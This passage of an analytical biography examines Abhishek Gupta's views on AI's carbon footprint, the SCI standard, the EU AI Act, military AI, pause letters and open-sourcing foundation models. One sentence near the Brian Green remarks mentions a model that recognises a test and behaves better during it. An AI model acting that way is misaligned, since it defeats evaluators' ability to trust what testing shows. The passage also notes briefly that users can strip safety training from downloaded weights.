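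Gupta's claim that 90% of models never reach production has much weaker support. If true, it would mean that the environmental impact of training most models can't be spread over later use. The figure was already in circulation. The Next Web's *Why 90% of machine learning models never hit the market* (2021) attributed it to VentureBeat. It probably comes from an article in which VentureBeat (2019) asked, without giving a source for the number, why "only 13% of data science projects, or just one out of every 10" made it into production.

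The claim may have started as a misreading of a survey that Siegel mentions in *Models Are Rarely Deployed*, in which 13% of data scientists said their models were *always* deployed. Siegel's own poll is closer to Gupta's claim, because most respondents said that 20% or fewer of the models they meant to deploy had been deployed. But the poll had only 114 responses, and Siegel called for further research.

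Larger business surveys give much higher success rates. Gartner (2022) found that 54% of AI projects went from pilot to production on average, and Gartner (2024) put the figure at 48%. These surveys count projects, and a successful project may train twenty models and use one, so Gupta could be right about models even though about half of projects succeed. The share of energy spent on discarded models is a better measure of environmental cost than the share of models discarded, since many of those models may be tiny. The Olmo 3 records are much better evidence for his point than the 90% figure.

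### The five cars

In his essay, Gupta also cited the well-known estimate that training a single large language model could emit nearly as much carbon as five cars do over their lifetimes. The figure came from a 2019 study by Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum, who estimated emissions of about 626,000 pounds (284 tonnes) of carbon dioxide.

That estimate covered neural architecture search, in which a program tries thousands of possible designs to find a good one, rather than the training of a single model. The same study put the emissions from training BERT, a widely used language model of the time, at about 1,400 pounds, less than 1/400 as much. VentureBeat's report on SECure had described the larger figure more accurately, as the emissions from "training and searching" a model.

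The estimate for the search was also wrong. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), David Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, where the search had run, put the true figure at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower. Strubell's team had assumed average American data centres and older chips, which made the estimate about five times too high. They had also assumed that the program tested its designs at full size, when it used a small stand-in task, which inflated the estimate by a further factor of nearly nineteen. Outsiders could not easily have known either fact, so the episode also supports the disclosure Gupta wanted. But the correction appeared months before his essay, and he should have used it.

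The car comparison Gupta repeated was badly wrong for the system it described, but it is now too low for large models. Morrison and colleagues, who include Strubell, estimate that the final training of Olmo 3's larger base model released 503 tonnes, equivalent to nearly nine cars, and that model is far from the largest. The whole Olmo 3 family accounted for about fifteen times the disputed 284 tonnes.

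### The case against scale

In the podcast Gupta criticised the field's "fetish" for scale. He was more careful in his essay, where he acknowledged that large models were impressive engineering but said that "in many cases" a smaller system, or no AI at all, would do.

He was right to expect energy use to become a serious problem. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024. It projected that this would more than double to about 945 by 2030, mainly because of AI. Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI, a research group.

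But the extra computation has proved more valuable than the word "fetish" implies. In July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best secondary-school students, which was enough for a gold medal. The year before, Google DeepMind's more specialised systems had scored 28 points, one short of gold. A speech recogniser that doubles its emissions for a tiny gain was a fair example in 2021, but it was a poor guide to what much larger systems would do.

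Developers can also use more computation without making models larger. OpenAI had increased training computation about a hundredfold with each generation of its GPT models, but Epoch AI found that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. Much of the recent progress comes from training models to reason at length before they answer. The last stages of training the larger Olmo 3 model took seventeen times as much energy for the reasoning version as for the ordinary one, but added only 6.5% to the energy used for the shared base model.

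The environmental impact shifts to inference, because a reasoning model writes far more text for each answer. Olmo 3's practice answers during this training averaged over 10,000 tokens, or pieces of words. Gupta's advice to use the smallest system that will do the job therefore remains good, and it now also applies to how much text the system generates, since a simple task like sorting an email doesn't need a 10,000-token answer.

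### The SCI since 2022

The SCI has progressed much further than SECure. ISO published its first version as an international standard in March 2024, under the title *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) specification* (ISO/IEC 21031:2024). Companies including Microsoft, Accenture and UBS have contributed worked examples, according to the Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) Specification Achieves ISO Standard Status*. The standard is voluntary and sets no maximum score.

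The foundation soon loosened one rule that Gupta had defended on the podcast. The ISO version defines I as *marginal* carbon intensity, the emissions from the power plants that respond when someone uses a little more electricity. Version 1.1 also allows the grid *average*, according to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of sci*.

The choice between marginal and average carbon intensity can greatly change a score. On a grid that runs mostly on hydropower and averages 40 g/kWh, but meets extra demand by burning gas at 400 g/kWh, the example service would score 4.5 g by the marginal method and 0.9 g by the average. Marginal intensity is better for deciding whether to run an extra job, which was Gupta's purpose, but average figures are easier to find. Teams have to disclose which method they used, but someone who compares only the scores will be misled.

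In December 2025 the Green Software Foundation ratified a version for AI, which more than 20 organisations, including Gupta's former employers Microsoft and BCG, had helped shape. It covers an AI system from data preparation to retirement, and developers can count emissions per token instead of per request. The foundation planned to submit it to ISO in the second quarter of 2026, according to the project timeline in *Measure AI's Carbon Footprint with Purpose*.

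The Green Software Foundation's *SCI for AI Specification Ratified* describes one score for the provider, covering development and training, and another for the consumer, covering inference and monitoring. If a provider publishes its score, it can no longer make its training look negligible by predicting billions of uses. But a buyer who sees only the consumer score learns nothing about the training or the failed runs.

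## Regulation, military AI and company governance (2021–2024)

The Software Carbon Intensity standard is voluntary, but Gupta also wanted the law to address AI's environmental harm. In the June 2022 podcast on carbon accounting, he criticised the European Union's AI Act, then a draft. The draft put its heaviest duties, such as risk management and human oversight, on "high-risk" systems, which it defined mostly by their use.

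Gupta thought these categories were too rigid and feared that new ones might be impossible to add. He also wanted environmental harm to have the same standing as bias and privacy. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, so readers can check each complaint against the final text.

### Can the EU add to the high-risk list?

The Act lists eight high-risk areas, including education, employment and law enforcement, and names particular uses within each. Article 7 allows the European Commission to add a use, unless the European Parliament or the Council of member governments objects. The new use must fall within one of the eight areas and threaten health, safety or fundamental rights at least as much as those already listed. The original 2021 draft contained the same power, so Gupta's fear was mistaken as far as new uses were concerned.

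He was closer to the truth about new areas, which are slow but far from impossible to add. For example, companionship is not one of the eight areas, so if the Commission wanted chatbots sold as companions to carry the high-risk duties, it would have to propose a change to the Act, and Parliament and the Council would have to pass it. Article 112 requires the Commission to review the list every year. By August 2028, and every four years after that, it must also report on whether to extend the areas or add new ones.

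The final text also exempts a listed system from the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task such as sorting applications by date. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people.

Some rigidity is useful, because companies need to know their legal duties before they build a product. It is too early to say whether the EU has found the right balance. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them.

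### What the Act requires on energy

Gupta's environmental complaint has held up better. The test in Article 7 leaves out the environment, so the Commission cannot add a use to the list on the grounds that it consumes a lot of electricity.

The main energy requirement is that developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, document a model's known or estimated energy consumption and give the figure to regulators on request. They do not have to publish it, and most open-source models are exempt. The figure covers energy use rather than carbon emissions, so it does not reflect how clean the local grid is.

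The other provisions are weaker. The Act calls for technical standards on saving energy and encourages voluntary codes of conduct. The Commission must report by August 2028 on whether binding measures are needed for general-purpose models. Providers of high-risk systems must report incidents that seriously harm the environment, but ordinary electricity use would not count.

However, it would be hard to give energy use equal standing with bias through the high-risk list. A list of uses makes sense for bias, which depends on what a system decides and about whom, but energy use depends mostly on the size of the model and how often people run it. A small program that ranks job applicants may do serious harm with very little electricity, while a popular video generator may use a great deal and fall outside all eight areas. A duty based on total computation would fit Gupta's concern better. The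 Act already uses training computation to identify the most powerful models, though it does so because of their other risks.

### India and Canada

Than, Gupta and Jauhar (2021) examined an approach document on responsible AI from NITI Aayog, the policy think tank of the government of India, where Gupta was born. They thought a national strategy from a developing country could serve as a model for others, but complained that this one contained inaccuracies and lacked Indian context. They also objected to its "deterministic framing", a phrase that usually means treating the course of a technology as fixed, so that a government can do little except adapt.

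In another 2021 article, Gupta and Ameen Jauhar called for more Indian research on how to govern AI. Their call fits the criticism of the approach document, because a country that borrows its ethical framework from abroad may overlook problems specific to its own institutions.

A search found no statement by Gupta on Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. His lists of talks and videos end before the government introduced the bill in June 2022. The bill lapsed in January 2025, a few months after Gupta's death. In *Missed opportunities in AI regulation*, Brandusescu and Sieber (2025) argue that a series of missed opportunities delayed the bill until it failed, and that it was explicitly tied to economic development. Gupta and McKelvey had made a similar complaint in 2018 about Canada's priorities in funding AI, but that does not show what Gupta thought of the bill.

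### Military AI

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems made or used only for military purposes. Gupta took part in separate discussions of these systems at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), though the written record contains little about his contribution.

The first was an online series on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. According to UNIDIR's *Webinar series on the technological, military and legal aspects* (2020), the organisers collected questions beforehand so that speakers could address them in their opening briefings. Gupta, listed under Microsoft, was one of seven speakers in the technology session. The others included an Airbus representative and Jane Pinelis, from the US Defense Department's AI centre. Gupta's list of videos confirms that he was the speaker but describes only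 the subject of the series.

In December 2021 he joined Pinelis again for a panel on gender bias in military AI. The agenda for UNIDIR's *Does Military AI Have Gender?* (2021) gives the panel's aims but not the speakers' arguments. The panel discussed a report of the same name by Chandler (2021), who looked for bias in data collection, algorithms and computer processing. She recommended a gender-based review of military uses of AI.

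An invented example shows why such a review might matter. Suppose 18 of the 1,000 men and two of the 1,000 women in a town are fighters. A program trained on footage in which almost every fighter is male learns to label all the men as fighters. It finds 90% of the fighters, but it misses both female fighters and wrongly labels 982 civilian men. Adding footage of female fighters might help it find the two women, but wouldn't protect the 982 men, who are in danger because the program treats being male as evidence of fighting.

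In January 2021 the Montreal AI Ethics Institute published Gupta's *Making Responsible AI the Norm rather than the Exception*, a response to the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up. The commission had listed key considerations for developing and fielding AI responsibly. Gupta proposed a framework for putting them into practice, including a way to share knowledge and an evidence-based matrix for deciding which risks to tackle first.

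He based the framework on the advice he had given project managers, including his call for less friction. Reducing friction is riskier when the product is a weapon and the friction is a legal review or a human decision before an attack. The risk matrix could help if it identified when delay was worth keeping.

In February 2021 he also published an introductory essay on the ethics of AI in war. In January 2022 he spoke on the technical and organisational challenges of responsible AI at the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), Canada's electronic intelligence agency. According to Gupta's list of talks, its ethics office had invited him for Ethics Week. His seat on the "CSE Responsible AI Board" was a post at Microsoft, where he worked in the Commercial Software Engineering division, and had no connection with the Canadian agency. He later became a fellow at UNIDIR.

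### From citizens to chief executives

In 2022, while still at Microsoft, Gupta appeared on *Important, Not Important*, a podcast about science and society, in an hour-long episode called *Abhishek vs Terminator*. The host called for standardised ethics regulations wherever AI is used, then asked who should decide what is ethical and how to make sure companies comply. The show notes include these questions but not Gupta's answers.

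By February 2023 he had moved to BCG, where he often advised the people making the decisions. He was also a fellow at the BCG Henderson Institute, the firm's think tank. According to BCG, he studied how groups of people and machines could combine their different strengths to explore problems more widely and quickly.

The change of audience is clear in an article he wrote that month for VentureBeat with Steven Mills, Kes Sampanthar and Emily Dardaman. It discussed how leaders could keep the trust of employees, investors, partners and people affected by AI, groups whose aims may conflict. BCG says in a summary that leaders must decide which of these groups to consult and when. The four expected that, as AI improved, more people would find themselves "in the crosshairs of leaders' decisions" and demand to be heard.

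Gupta had approached the same relationship from the public's side when he discussed civic competence, since people can object without being invited. A company that chooses whom to consult can leave out its likely critics. But consultation has an advantage over a public campaign because it can change a product before anyone is harmed, as Gupta had urged at Harvard in 2021.

A month later, Candelon, Gupta and colleagues (2023) addressed top executives in *The CEO's Guide to the Generative AI Revolution*. Generative AI produces text, images or other material on request. OpenAI had released ChatGPT just over three months earlier. They wrote that users were finding and sharing ways to save time within hours of its release, and that organisations had been scrambling to keep up ever since.

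In the guide, BCG said that top executives should be responsible for the company's generative AI strategy. It also advised chief executives to concentrate on how the technology would affect their organisation and industry, and on the strategic choices that followed, rather than make full immersion in it their priority.

This partly addresses a problem Gupta had raised before, that the people with authority were often too far from the harm to take it seriously. Putting an executive in charge gives someone the power to stop a bad project. But an executive who knows little about how a model fails may not see why it should be stopped, and will depend on staff who are willing to report problems.

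Executives could read the guide in 15 minutes, which was less work than Gupta's reading lists had been for ordinary citizens at the Montreal meetups. The difference is understandable because chief executives have experts to advise them, but they also have far more influence over what gets built.

### Doubts about self-driving cars

In June 2023, Tech Brew asked Gupta which technologies made him most and least optimistic. He named only the one that made him least optimistic, self-driving cars. He said they still faced many hurdles, especially on roads "more chaotic than the sunny and well-governed testbeds" where companies were developing them.

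This was too pessimistic as a general judgement. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, was already selling driverless rides in Phoenix when he spoke. By the end of 2025 it also sold them in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and Baidu ran a driverless service in Wuhan, China.

His narrower point has held up better. Most of Waymo's early cities have mild weather and well-marked roads, and the company mapped them in detail before opening its service. Success there shows that the technology works, but it is much weaker evidence that it would work in a city where drivers ignore lanes and animals wander into traffic. Wuhan is a harder test than Phoenix, but an easier one than many cities in India.

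### The pause letters

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to "pause giant AI experiments". Two months later, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* describes the worry behind the letter as being that humans could lose control to machines that might outsmart and replace them.

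Gupta disliked such letters. "I find it difficult to sign letters that primarily serve as virtue signaling", he said in a 2023 interview quoted in TechTarget's *AI existential risk*. He complained that they lacked concrete action, or the clarity needed to support it, and used up attention without changing anything.

The complaint fits the one-sentence statement, which proposed no action, better than the March letter. That letter called on companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a pause if companies refused. It also called for audits, liability for harm and new regulators. These requests were clear, though the letter did not explain how anyone would verify a pause.

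Gupta was right that the letter failed in its immediate aim, since the leading laboratories kept training larger models. The letter may still have influenced governments. They paid much more attention to extreme risks later that year, and Britain held an international AI safety summit in November, but ChatGPT's popularity might have led to that anyway.

According to TechTarget, "Gupta and like-minded ethicists" argued more broadly that doomsday stories in the media waste time and confuse the discussion needed for good policy. They wanted people to learn about actual risks and work with engineers who had built real systems. The article does not separate Gupta's views from the others', so only the remarks about the letters are certainly his. In those remarks he criticised a method of campaigning and did not say how likely he thought extinction was.

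Brian Green, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, told the same outlet that solving immediate problems gives people practice for bigger ones in the future. This is plausible for skills such as testing systems and reporting incidents, which a company could learn by fixing a biased hiring tool, but less plausible for problems that a hiring tool does not have, such as a model that recognises a test and behaves better during it.

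### Whether to release powerful models

Gupta's work on open-source AI shows that he took some extreme risks seriously. He was one of more than twenty co-authors of *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a September 2023 paper by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues. Foundation models are large, general models that developers can adapt to many tasks. In the paper, open-sourcing a model means publishing its design and its weights (the numbers set during training) so that anyone can run or change it.

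Seger and colleagues agreed that openness had usually done more good than harm. It lets outsiders inspect a model, speeds up progress and spreads control beyond a few companies. But they argued that some models likely to appear soon could pose risks extreme enough to outweigh those benefits, and that developers should not open-source such models, at least at first. The main difficulty is that release is irreversible. A company can correct or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded, and users can remove the safety training from those copies.

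In a March 2021 essay, Gupta had argued that free and open-source software should be the future of responsible AI. That view is compatible with restricting the most powerful models, because the essay was about tools for making AI more responsible, and a program that checks a model for bias is much less dangerous than a highly capable model. But such restrictions leave more control with the large companies whose dominance had worried him in his writing on the environment. The 2023 paper therefore explored other ways to keep the benefits of openness, such as giving outside researchers access to a model without publishing its weights.

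In 2024, Gupta was listed to speak about open-sourcing AI models at two software conferences. His talk at AI_dev Europe, a conference for open-source AI developers, was titled *Open Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, which closely follows the paper's title. In August, he was scheduled to give a 45-minute talk, "Balancing Innovation and Safety: Navigating the Dilemma of Open-Sourcing AI Models", at FOSSY, a free software conference in Portland, Oregon, organised by the Software Freedom Conservancy. The conference listings do not include the content of either talk, so the joint paper remains the best guide to his position.
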